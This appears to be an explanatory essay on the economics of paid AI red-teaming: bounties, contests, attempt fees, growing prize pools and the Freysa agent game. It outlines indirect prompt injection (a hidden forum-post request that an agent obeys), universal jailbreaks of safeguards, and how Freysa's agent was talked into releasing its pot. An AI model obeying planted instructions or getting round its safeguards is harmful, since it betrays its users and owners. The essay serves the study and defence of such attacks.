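# Paying people to attack AI systems: attempt fees, prizes for breaks, pay for defenders and growing prize pools

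## What is being bought when people are paid to attack an AI system?

Red teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when its red teams played the Soviet Union, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security adopted it later, and AI developers after that. Many developers, and some governments, now pay outsiders to attack AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw in its products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Four AI companies put up $300,000 for a single contest in October 2026, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

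A large language model generates text in reply to text. Its developer trains it to decline certain requests and often adds filters around it. Suppose a shop's chatbot is forbidden to use rude language, and a visitor gets it to swear by wrapping the request in a pretext. Nobody has been harmed, but the safeguard has failed, which is called a break. An input that makes a model produce what its safeguards forbid is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Not every break earns money. When OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March, it gave rude language as an example of what it would not pay for. For payment purposes, a break is whatever the rules count as one, so someone has to write the rules before anyone can be paid.

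AI agents, which browse websites, read mail and take actions for their users, are open to a different kind of attack. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never talk to the agent, but hides instructions in a web page or forum post for it to come across. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a forum thread in which one post contains a hidden request for a poem about cheese, and the agent includes the poem with its summary. This is harmless, but the same fault is serious if the hidden request concerns the user's private files.

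### Why pay outsiders?

AI companies have their own staff to test their systems. OpenAI once asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix security weaknesses. It has since brought in an outside firm and raised its bounties, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

One reason to pay outsiders is that developers often fail to foresee how their own system will go wrong. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that people who took no part in building a system may find it easier to adopt an attacker's skills. The skilled attackers among them can be hard to identify in advance. Kahn reports that the best attacker on the original contest site of Gray Swan, an AI security company, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

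Outside testers also make the results easier to believe. A developer that picks its own testers, sets their incentives and decides what to publish can favor flattering results without meaning to.

Developers still need their own staff, because AI systems differ a good deal from one another and insiders know theirs. Crowds of outsiders usually have limited time and see the model only through its public interface, whereas developers sometimes give selected experts a version without safeguards, as Feffer and colleagues found in the six exercises they examined.

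### From software bugs to AI

These payments are modelled on the software bug bounty, a company's standing offer to pay people who find and report flaws in its product. More severe flaws usually earn more. A bounty also gives the finder a lawful buyer, as an alternative to publishing the flaw or selling it to someone else. Thousands of organisations run disclosure or bounty programmes, and the rewards total millions of dollars a year, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on reporting flaws in AI systems.

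In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) raised the possibility of "AI-specific exploit bounties" without proposing a plan for them. They asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer them, and whether a government or philanthropist could pay when a vendor could not or would not, for instance for free machine-learning software from a university. They also asked whether red teaming could catch most of the serious vulnerabilities, or whether AI systems have too many points of attack.

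In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", arguing that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal channel for doing so. They said a pilot would need to set payment rates for findings of different severity, a way to evaluate submissions, a timetable for disclosure and a process for fixes. They also warned that a badly specified bounty could lead people to do useless work, and that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to provide strong assurance.

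They also warned that the analogy with software bugs is imperfect, because a programmer can usually patch a bug, while a weakness in a trained model may have no ready fix. They thought a sponsor might still reasonably pay for a report of such a weakness, since accurate documentation of a system's faults is worth something to its users. The sponsor would then be paying for the finding without the repair, which software bounties had mostly bundled together.

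Twitter offered a bounty in 2021 for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and by 2023 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had bounty programmes that covered AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later ran an invitation-only scheme that offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against a safeguard it had not yet released.

### Who takes part, and what each wants

The sponsor provides the money and wants findings. The attacker tries to break the system. The defender built or configured the system and benefits if the attacks fail. A judge, who may be a person, a panel or a program, decides which attempts count, and a platform hosts the event and connects the other parties. One organisation can fill several of these roles. A company that runs a bounty on its own product, for example, is often the sponsor, defender and judge.

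A spring 2025 contest on AI agents divided the roles among more organizations. Gray Swan hosted it. According to the company's contest page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the $171,800 in prize money with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and experts from the British and American institutes judged the entries.

Attackers want money, but they will also work for other rewards. The ten best in that contest won fast-tracked job interviews, and Gray Swan paid cash to 161 people out of the thousands who took part. Most entrants therefore worked for nothing, which is a large part of why contests look cheap to sponsors. Attackers also need predictable judging, because they have to know what will count when deciding whether to spend a weekend on a system.

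The defender wants to hear about a weakness before a criminal finds it, but it also wants to announce that nobody found one. When the defender judges the reports, each rejection saves it money and embarrassment. The main check on this incentive is its reputation among attackers, since people who feel cheated do not come back.

Platforms depend on both sides returning. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. His company had to work hard to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking.

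### Three different purchases

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, says in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that developers use findings to "improve or validate" their safeguards. Improving a safeguard calls for different evidence than validating one. A sponsor may also want the attacks themselves as data.

A sponsor that wants to improve its system needs a list of weaknesses that its engineers can fix. One clear report of each weakness is enough, and a duplicate is worth almost nothing. OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. It will also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they open a direct path to user harm and discrete steps would fix them. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's security bounty now pays a multiplier for high-quality reports because a reliable demonstration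 helps engineers isolate the bug.

Validation requires measuring how hard the system is to break. Failed attempts matter as much as successful ones, and so does a record of who tried and for how long. Anthropic invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that blocks dangerous scientific content. It gave them ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got one of Anthropic's models to answer all ten in detail. In total, 183 people actively took part. If Anthropic had kept only the successful reports, it would have learned very little about how hard the system was to break. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes competitions as a way to assess how secure current systems are under attack.

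Buyers of attack data want many varied attempts, each reliably labelled. Developers can use this data to train a model to resist attacks or to test the next model. Microsoft ran a contest to attack a simulated e-mail assistant, and Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) published the attacks as a dataset in *LLMail-Inject*. Anthropic had earlier released 38,961 attacks from one of its own exercises.

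A made-up case shows how the value of the same spending depends on which of the three the sponsor meant to buy. A sponsor pays $100 for every break and spends $10,000 in total. Attackers make 2,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed, all through the same weakness. If the sponsor wanted a list of things to fix, it paid $10,000 for one entry. If it wanted data, it got 100 successful examples at $100 each, plus 1,900 failed attempts. If it wanted a measurement, it got a success rate of 5 per cent, which would change with different attackers or incentives.

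If the sponsor pays only for weaknesses nobody has reported before, the list of weaknesses improves. But the success rate becomes harder to interpret, because attackers stop using the method that works best and look for others. The sponsor also gets more varied data, though very likely less of it.

Programmes often pay for several things at once. Anthropic gives four aims for its current bounty: finding universal jailbreaks, continuously assessing its safeguards, testing whether its monitoring detects attacks, and drawing reports of publicly available jailbreaks into one legitimate channel. Even a failed attack can help test the monitoring if it shows whether the attempt was detected.

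### How the money moves

A sponsor has several instruments to choose from, and the important differences are in who bears the cost of a failed attempt.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Sponsor | An attacker whose finding meets criteria announced in advance | After the judge accepts the finding |
| Leaderboard purse | Sponsor | The attackers with the best scores | At the end of a round or contest |
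| Attempt fee | Attacker | The platform, sponsor, defender or prize pool, depending on the rules | At each attempt |
| Deposit | Attacker | The same attacker if the report proves valid; otherwise whoever the rules name | On submission, with the refund after judging |
| Growing pool | Usually the failed attackers, through their fees, often on top of a starting sum from the sponsor | The attacker who achieves the break | When the system breaks |
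| Defender's stake | Defender or sponsor | Whoever breaks the system; the owner recovers it if nobody does | At the break, or at the end of the contest |
| Defender's income | Sponsor, or attackers through their fees | Defender | For as long as the system holds |

OpenAI's reward for breaking its biological safeguards is a bounty in this sense. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five test questions, with smaller awards for partial wins at the company's discretion. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing private programme whose members sign non-disclosure agreements.

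Attempt fees and prizes can be combined. In Freysa, a 2024 game, people paid to send messages to an AI agent guarding a pot of money, and the fees from failed attempts increased the pot.

An attacker can judge most of these arrangements by the break-even probability, the chance of success at which the expected prize equals the cost of trying. If an attempt costs c and the prize is V, the break-even probability is c/V. With a $10 fee and a $1,000 prize, it is 1 per cent, and an attacker who rates their chances lower than that should expect to lose money on average. Bounties charge no fee, but they take time. If someone values their time at $50 an hour and expects to need 100 hours, the attempt costs them $5,000, so the break-even probability is 20 per cent for a $25,000 prize and 10 per cent for a $50,000 prize.

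### What an organiser has to settle

In April 2024 the European Union was about to require adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, but its AI Act did not say how to do it. That month Rehse, Valet and Walter, three economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, published *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*. They treat red teaming as a process that produces information and ask what rules would make that information useful. Their proposal includes no experiment, but it covers well the choices to be made before paying people to attack AI systems.

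They start with the goal, because without one nobody can tell when a model has been tested enough. Their goal is to determine how difficult it is to elicit unwanted behaviour in a particular context of use. They use effort as a proxy for difficulty, and money spent or the attackers' skill can serve as a proxy for effort. Context matters because the invention that is fine in a novelist's assistant would be a fault in a news service. They accept that no amount of testing can rule out unwanted behaviour, so the result should be a likelihood of failure at a given level of effort. A regulator can then decide whether that likelihood is tolerable, much as it does for other products.

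Rehse and colleagues separate the roles of red teamer, validator, organiser and model developer, and argue that the developer should be independent of the others. Validators check whether an input belongs to the agreed context, whether the output is unwanted, and how bad it is. In company exercises, attackers had often graded themselves, which makes it hard to pay by results because attackers who are paid per success have an incentive to overcount.

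They propose that the reward rise with the behaviour's harmfulness and novelty, written as g(harm, novelty). They leave the form of g open, but a sponsor has to choose one. If the sponsor adds the two components, an attacker can make a living from trivial but new findings. If the sponsor multiplies them, a trivial finding earns almost nothing however original it is, and so does a serious one that somebody has already reported.

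A bonus for new findings also helps coordinate hundreds of attackers when no one assigns tasks, because it gives each of them a reason to look where the others have not. Feffer and colleagues describe an exercise that shows why this is needed. People short of time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to produce there.

A novelty bonus is less suited to measuring how hard a system is to break than the ZEW brief implies. That difficulty depends on the easiest way to make the system fail, and the bonus pays attackers to abandon the easiest way once somebody has reported it. The scheme would produce a good list of weaknesses, but to measure difficulty as well, the organiser would have to log the effort behind every attempt, including the failed ones, or run a separate trial in which attackers lose nothing by repeating a known attack.

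Organisers also have to decide whether a programme is ongoing or time-limited and how many kinds of flaw it accepts. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) compares programmes on these and other "design levers" from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group.

Reporting has been the weakest part of the practice. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, and they found no standard for what an organiser should disclose. Rehse and colleagues want standardised reports so that regulators can compare models. Publishing working attacks in full would also make them available to people who could misuse them, but a standard report could still give the number of attackers, the hours, the money and the success rate without including the attacks themselves.

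Rehse and colleagues propose that the developer pay for the attacks, as companies pay for their own financial audits, with help for small firms. Since attackers earn more when a model fails more often, a developer that tests thoroughly beforehand pays less. But, like a financial auditor, an organiser that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to go easy on them.

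## How large must a prize be before people attack, and does a larger one bring better attacks?

For someone who cares only about money, an attack is worth making when the chance of success p, multiplied by the prize V, exceeds the cost c in time and fees. To attract such a person, a sponsor must therefore offer more than the break-even prize, c/p.

In practice, attackers have competitors and often don't know whether the system can be broken. Each of these facts raises the prize a sponsor has to offer.

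### Competing for the same prize

Someone who puts in $5,000 worth of time and has a 20 per cent chance of success needs a $25,000 prize to break even if nobody else is trying. If ten such people work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. If the sponsor draws one winner from those who succeed, each person has a tenth of that chance of winning, about 8.9 per cent, and the break-even prize rises to about $56,000.

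With N attackers, each one's chance of winning is [1 − (1 − p)^N]/N. In this example, a $25,000 prize is enough to attract one attacker, and a $50,000 prize is enough to attract eight. Having eight attackers instead of one raises the sponsor's chance of hearing about the weakness from 20 to 83 per cent.

Competition hurts attackers most when they have to do the work before they learn that someone has beaten them to it. Sridhar and Ng (2021) explain in *Hacking for good* that two people can find the same software flaw independently, but the company pays a bounty only to the first, and others can keep finding the flaw until the company fixes it. The median programme in their data took 52 days to resolve a report. Fixing flaws faster could in principle make the same prize more attractive, but Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of resolution time on the number of reports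 once they corrected for busy programmes being slower.

### When the system may be unbreakable

Large programs nearly always contain more bugs, but a particular safeguard on an AI model may have no weakness that an attacker can find. Let q be the attacker's initial belief that the system is breakable, and let p now be the chance that each attempt succeeds if it is. If the system is breakable, n attempts in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If it is unbreakable, they fail for certain. By Bayes' rule, the belief that the system is breakable after n failures is

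q(1 − p)^n / [q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q].

The next attempt succeeds with probability p times this belief, so the break-even prize is c / (p × belief). For example, an attacker might start out 80 per cent sure that the system is breakable, have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding per attempt if it is, and pay $10 per attempt.

| Failures so far | Belief that the system is breakable | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|
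| 0 | 80% | $1,250 |
| 100 | 59% | $1,683 |
| 200 | 35% | $2,866 |
| 300 | 16% | $6,098 |
| 481 | 3% | $32,435 |

The break-even prize can also be written as (c/p) × [1 + (1 − q)/(q(1 − p)^n)]. The c/p is the $1,000 an attacker would need if they were certain the system was breakable. The rest compensates for doubt and grows by about 1 per cent with every failure. The first failure adds about $2.50 to the prize and the 481st adds more than $300, so a prize pool that grows by a fixed sum after each failure eventually falls below the break-even prize.

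Since a failure can only lower the belief, an attacker who finds that the next attempt isn't worth making should stop for good. Other people's failures also lower the belief, if the attacker hears about them. When everybody sees every result, a hundred identical attackers give up sooner than one attacker would, but after about the same total number of attempts.

Real attackers are not identical, so they should learn less from one another's failures. Suppose the first 100 failures came from weaker attackers, who had a 0.2 per cent chance per attempt. Our attacker's break-even prize would then rise from $1,250 to $1,305, compared with $1,683 had our attacker made those failures. The formula also holds p fixed. In practice, p falls because attackers usually try their best ideas first, but rises as they get to know the system.

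The benefit of doubling a prize depends on how hard the system is to break. In the example above, a $25,000 prize justifies attempts until 455 have failed, and a $50,000 prize until 526 have. The extra 71 attempts raise the overall chance of a break only from 79.2 to 79.6 per cent, so the additional $25,000 is badly spent. If the system is harder, with a 1 in 2,500 chance of success per attempt, and everything else is the same, the prize must be $31,250 for even the first attempt to break even. Attackers who work this out won't try for $25,000, but for $50,000 they will make up to about 3,465 attempts between them, with a 60 per cent chance that one succeeds.

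So a larger prize does most when the old one was too small to make a kind of attack worth trying.

### Hiding results and sharing the prize

Contestants try less hard when they see attempts failing, but a sponsor may be able to limit this loss of effort without raising the prize. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) studied contests for an invention that may turn out to be impossible. The sponsor wants one success and can either give the whole prize to the first person who succeeds or share it equally among everyone who succeeds by a deadline. It can also announce successes as they happen or keep them hidden until the end. A contest to find a weakness that may not exist has the same structure.

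Contests usually give the whole prize to the first person to succeed and announce the win at once. Halac and colleagues show that this does at least as well as only sharing the prize or only hiding successes. But sharing the prize and hiding successes together can do better.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Two attackers compete for $1,000 over two rounds, and each attempt costs $90. There is a 50 per cent chance that the system is breakable, and if it is, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. Both attackers try in the first round. The table gives the expected reward from a second attempt for an attacker whose first attempt failed. Where successes are public, it assumes that the other attacker also failed, because otherwise the sponsor would no longer need a success.

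| Who gets the prize | Successes | Expected reward from a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed | Announced | $75 |
| First to succeed | Hidden | $62.50 |
| Everyone who succeeds | Announced | $75 |
| Everyone who succeeds | Hidden | $104 |

When both attackers know that both failed, their belief that the system is breakable drops from 50 to 20 per cent. A successful attacker would receive $750 on average, because the other might succeed in the same round and take half the prize. The expected reward from another attempt is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × $750, or $75, which is less than the $90 cost, so both give up.

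If the sponsor hides the results and shares the prize, an attacker who failed must allow for a one in six chance that the other attacker succeeded. If the other did succeed, the system must be breakable, and a second attempt has a 50 per cent chance of earning $500, which makes it worth $250. Otherwise, a second attempt is worth $75, as before. The average is $104, so both try again. The chance that at least one of them breaks the system over the two rounds rises from 37.5 to 46.9 per cent.

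Hiding the results without sharing the prize lowers an attacker's expected reward to $62.50, because there is nothing left to win if the other attacker has already succeeded.

Halac and colleagues also worked out when a sponsor should do this. The answer depends on what an attempt would be worth to an attacker who knew the system was breakable. If a chance at half the prize would not be worth the cost of an attempt, the sponsor should announce successes and pay only the first. If a chance at an equal share would be worth the cost even after every contestant had succeeded, the sponsor should hide successes and share the prize. In between, it should share the prize and stay silent until a set number of people have succeeded. That number is the most people who could split the prize with an attempt still worth its cost. With a 1 per cent chance of success, a $10 cost and a $25,000 prize, it is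 25.

These results hold for identical attackers, for a sponsor that needs only one success, and for contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one. Sponsors of AI red teaming often want several different breaks, which gives them another reason to share the prize. In practice, though, a company that learns of a serious weakness wants to fix it immediately, and the fix would reveal that somebody had succeeded or make the system harder for everyone else to break halfway through the contest. Attackers also have to trust the sponsor to divide the money honestly when they can't see how many people have succeeded.

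According to Halac and colleagues, successful attackers have no reason to spoil the scheme by announcing their success if the prize, split among all the attackers, would still repay each one's effort. An announcement would prove that the system can be broken, which would encourage their rivals and shrink their own share.

### Planting a flaw

A sponsor can also make sure there is something to find. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, proposed that companies insert a bug before opening a bounty programme and pay whoever finds it. The planted bug is useful to the company only because it attracts searchers, who may also find real bugs.

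In Gersbach and colleagues' model, each person has a private cost of searching and takes part only if the expected winnings exceed it. The company divides a fixed prize budget between real bugs and planted ones, and chooses how hard the planted ones are to find. The researchers prove that planting several bugs works no better than planting one, because a prize on the easiest planted bug draws in more searchers per dollar than a prize on a harder one.

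The paper's numerical example, restated in dollars, has two potential searchers, each with a search cost equally likely to be anything from zero to $10,000. There is a 50 per cent chance that a real bug exists. If it does, each person who searches has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and finding it is worth $20,000 to the company. The prize budget is $5,000. If the company spends all of it on the real bug, only people with costs below about $1,210 take part. If it moves some of the money to a planted bug that every searcher finds, people with costs up to about $2,220 take part. The chance of finding the real bug, if it exists, rises from 12 to 21 per cent, and the company's expected gain after paying the prizes rises from about $880 to $1,110. With a budget above roughly $9,400, the planted bug would add nothing because the prize for the real bug would be attractive enough by itself.

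The model's weakness is that it treats searching as a single decision. Anyone who makes the effort to search has a chance of finding every bug, real or planted. If searchers can work out what a planted bug is likely to look like, they may look only for that one and then stop. The company then pays for a bug it already knew about. The method works best when finding the planted bug takes the same kind of work as finding the real ones.

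Planting a flaw is also easier in ordinary software than in an AI model. A programmer can add a bug and remove it later, but a developer who deliberately weakened a model's safeguards might create more weaknesses than it intended. Hiding a dummy secret for attackers to extract would be safer, but it would encourage only people looking for leaks.

Searchers also need to know that the company really planted a bug, especially if nobody finds it. Gersbach and colleagues suggest three ways to prove this. The company can send participants an encrypted copy of the altered code and have a trusted third party release the keys afterwards. It can publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that it cannot alter later, and open it when the contest ends. Or it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the bug exists without revealing where it is. Only the zero-knowledge proof would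 convince people before they start searching, and it needs specialised tools. A notary's statement would be simpler.

Planted bugs could also help with measurement, because if no one reports an easy one, the company has reason to doubt that anybody looked very hard. Fewer than a quarter of submissions to the main bounty platforms are valid, so Gersbach and colleagues suggest that companies could also give priority to reports from people who found the planted bug.

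### What happened when companies paid more

Economists measure how strongly a quantity responds to price by its elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. If the elasticity of bug reports with respect to rewards is 0.2, raising rewards by 10 per cent brings 2 per cent more reports.

Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports, to estimate how the number of valid reports responds to the size of the bounty. For the median programme, they estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, which they said was the first academic estimate. In their main regressions, doubling the average bounty was associated with about half an extra valid report a month, when the median programme received four. They concluded that bug hunters are largely motivated by something other than money, so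 small companies can benefit from bounties too. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to such companies.

Sridhar and Ng's data had no measure of how serious each bug was, so a company that doubled its rewards and received the same number of reports about much more dangerous flaws would seem to have gained nothing. They acknowledge that they probably underestimated the response to higher rewards for this reason. Managers at HackerOne told them that newcomers hardly react to the size of the reward, because they want experience and exposure, while the best hunters react more.

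Google's data are better suited to the question. In July 2024 Google made the first substantial increase since 2013 to the rewards in its main bug bounty programme. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, counting only distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities. The paper's authors are all affiliated with Google Research.

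| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| In the most important products | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall elasticity is close to the HackerOne estimate, but the response differed greatly between kinds of bug. Reports about Google's most important products, which it calls Tier 0, increased about tenfold. The share of bugs in ordinary products fell by half, so at least some of the increase seems to have come from people changing targets.

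This fits the arithmetic of the hard and easy systems. People were already finding the easy bugs at the old price, and paying more for them brought in few others. For the hardest targets, the old reward may have been too low for the work.

The elasticity of 7.24 is imprecise, as the width of its interval shows, because so few bugs were found before the increase. Wang and colleagues' percentages imply about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before it and about 20 in the six months after. Google also redrew the product categories in its reward table in the month of the increase, which may have affected how its staff classified some bugs. The response also looks weaker when bugs are grouped by severity instead of importance. Average rewards for high-severity and critical bugs more than tripled, but the number of these bugs rose by only 55 per cent.

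The evidence that the higher rewards caused the change is fairly good for Tier 0 and weak for bugs overall. Wang and colleagues tested whether the number of bugs jumped in July 2024 beyond any existing trend, and found a statistically significant jump in Tier 0 bugs but not in the total. There was no significant change in two other Google programmes whose reward tables stayed the same. But six months is a short time to look for an effect, because good bugs can take months to find. The number of Tier 0 bugs seemed to decline later in 2025, perhaps because people had already found the easier ones.

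Google's monthly spending, calculated by multiplying the average reward by the number of bugs, rose from about $53,000 before the increase to $202,000 after it. Google spent roughly $11,500 more for each additional bug, nearly three times the new average reward of $4,175, because it also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway. Counting only Tier 0 bugs, it spent nearly $50,000 more for each additional one. That may well be a bargain for a flaw that would let someone take over Google accounts, but a sponsor that mainly wants more reports would do better to raise only the top rewards.

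### Who responds to a larger reward

Wang and colleagues found that, under Google's higher rewards in 2024, existing participants found more of the valuable bugs and a small group of unusually productive people joined, but the number of newcomers did not noticeably increase. They suggest there are two kinds of participant: incidental researchers, who come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward makes writing it up worthwhile, and professionals, who depend on the income and go where the pay is best.

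Some of the productive newcomers may have left other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had no data from other programmes. The possibility matters more for AI, where skilled attackers are becoming scarce, according to Gray Swan's chief executive. When a few sponsors compete for the same few people, higher prizes will mostly move those people between sponsors until the money persuades others to learn the skills.

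Earlier research found that hunters also move towards newer programmes. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme gets about 40 per cent as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20 per cent after a year. Companies paid more for later bugs, but not enough to offset the lower chance of finding one, so hunters had good reason to switch to a newer programme. Twitter's programme was an exception, with discoveries staying almost constant.

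Sridhar and Ng agree that programmes receive fewer reports as they age, with a gap of 2.56 reports a month between relatively old and relatively young programmes. But they found no significant evidence that new programmes take reports away from existing ones. They argue that an earlier analysis by Maillart and colleagues may have confused cause and effect, because companies may join a platform when they see others receiving many reports. Sridhar's earlier thesis, *Hacking for Good*, also used HackerOne data, but found that new programmes did draw reports away and that age made no clear difference. The thesis and the article have consistent findings on price, so the elasticity looks more dependable than the other findings.

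If attackers leave because they are bored or have run out of ideas, a sponsor may achieve more with a new target or new people than with a larger prize. Maillart and colleagues favour new people. They found that each person can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in a programme, and that the total grows faster than the number of participants. They attribute this to people having different skills and habits, and so looking in different places. Sridhar and Ng suggest that a programme can offset the effects of its age by opening more of its code to attack.

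### Reputation, enjoyment and rival buyers

Many people attack systems when the prize is well below their break-even point. This can be rational, because they may enjoy the work, which lowers c and can even make it negative, or expect a success to bring them a job or a reputation, which adds to V. Sridhar and Ng report that most hunters on HackerOne work part time and that 27 per cent are full-time students. The median bounty hunters earn is $800. Sridhar and Ng also found that a company's fame made almost no difference to the number of reports it received, though someone hoping to be hired may still prefer a famous company that pays modestly.

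Legal safety also affects whether people report vulnerabilities. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, nearly a quarter said they had kept a vulnerability to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. A larger bounty would not have helped, because these companies had not said they would accept reports. A promise not to sue costs less than a larger prize and may bring in findings that people already have.

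People who find a flaw may also be able to sell it to an exploit broker, who buys working attacks and resells them, often without telling the software's maker. Wang and colleagues say brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but only for a much narrower selection of bugs. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Sridhar and Ng that hunters are more likely to report a flaw when criminals would pay little for it. Stolen social media logins are worth little, for example, while access to bank accounts is easy to turn into money. Sridhar and Ng estimated that financial companies receive about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, which fits his account, though banks may simply have better security.

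When there is a rival buyer, the sponsor's prize must be large enough to make searching worthwhile and must compare well enough with the other offer that the finder brings the result to the sponsor. A bounty rarely has to match a broker's price, because many people will accept less to stay within the law, publish under their own name and avoid helping criminals. But raising the prize won't win over someone willing to sell to either buyer if it stays far below the broker's offer.

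A sponsor also does not have to compete on price. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model, developed with researchers from MIT and Harvard, of the trade in "0days", which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. It concludes that the market is "not controlled by price alone". In the model, paying for better tools to find vulnerabilities is a more efficient way to use up attackers' stock of them, because defenders then find and fix the same flaws. HackerOne makes its money from defenders' spending, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because a fix makes a broker's copy of a flaw worthless whatever the broker paid.

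### OpenAI's higher bounties

OpenAI has offered larger rewards for both AI jailbreaks and ordinary security flaws. For GPT-5.6, it doubled its biology bounty from $25,000 to $50,000. In the example where each attacker spends $5,000 worth of time, the same increase made it worthwhile for seven more people to take part. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's larger bounty had a similar effect.

To find out, they would need to know how many people took part before and after the increase, how long they worked, and how many breaks OpenAI accepted. Because of the non-disclosure agreements, neither the company's public pages nor the attackers are likely to provide these numbers. OpenAI has a reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, since they could help someone looking for dangerous biological information, but it could publish the number of participants and the hours they spent without that risk.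 Even then the comparison would be difficult, because OpenAI also changed the model and made a time-limited bounty permanent when it raised the reward. The studies of HackerOne and Google don't answer the question, since they concern steady streams of software bugs rather than a single large prize for an attack that may be impossible.

In November 2026 OpenAI also raised its rewards for security flaws in its products. According to Help Net Security, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Google's experience suggests that the larger rewards for medium flaws will bring in relatively few additional reports and that the increases at the top will have more effect.

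Two of the other changes aim to keep hunters from leaving. A five-tier loyalty programme pays larger bonuses to hunters in higher tiers, which gives productive ones a reason to stay when another company launches a bounty. Short campaigns with their own bonus pools will reward people who test newly released features, where the easy bugs haven't yet been found.

OpenAI is also applying the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision, and paying the difference on bounties it awarded in the previous 30 days. Hunters have already done the work on those reports, so the extra money can't bring in more of it, but it does make prompt reporting safer. If hunters expected rewards to rise and thought OpenAI would pay earlier reports at the old rate, they would have a reason to hold back their findings, leaving the flaws open in the meantime.

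## What happens when failed attempts enlarge the prize?

A sponsor whose prize is too small to attract anyone can put up more money, or it can charge for each attempt and add the fees to the prize, so that the people who fail pay for the increase. The best-known case is the Freysa game of November 2024.

On the evening of 22 November, Freysa's developers put an AI agent in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever got it to release the pot would keep all of it. The first message cost $10. Each message raised the price of the next by 0.78 per cent, up to a maximum of $4,500, and 70 per cent of every fee went into the pot, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The pot started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent*, a summary of the game's published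 code.

The first 481 messages failed. A participant called p0pular.eth won $47,316 with the 482nd, which got the agent to treat its function for paying out money as a way to accept a donation. By then 195 people had taken part, and the game had lasted about a week.

The programmer Simon Willison is sceptical of such challenges when they depend on a hidden prompt, but he pointed out in *0xfreysa/agent* (2024) that Freysa's developers had published both the agent's instructions and the source code. Players therefore knew what they had to overcome and could rehearse on other models before paying for a message.

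### The fee catches up with the pool

Although the pot grew in Freysa, each attempt was a worse bet than the last because the fee grew too.

Let f be the fee for a message, g the rate at which the fee rises, and s the share of the fee that goes into the pool. When a message fails, the pool grows by sf and the next fee grows by gf, so the fee rises by g/s dollars for every dollar the pool gains. In Freysa, this is 0.0078/0.7, or 1.11 cents. Once the money from fees is much larger than the starting sum, the fee is close to 1.11 per cent of the pool, so the break-even probability is also close to 1.11 per cent.

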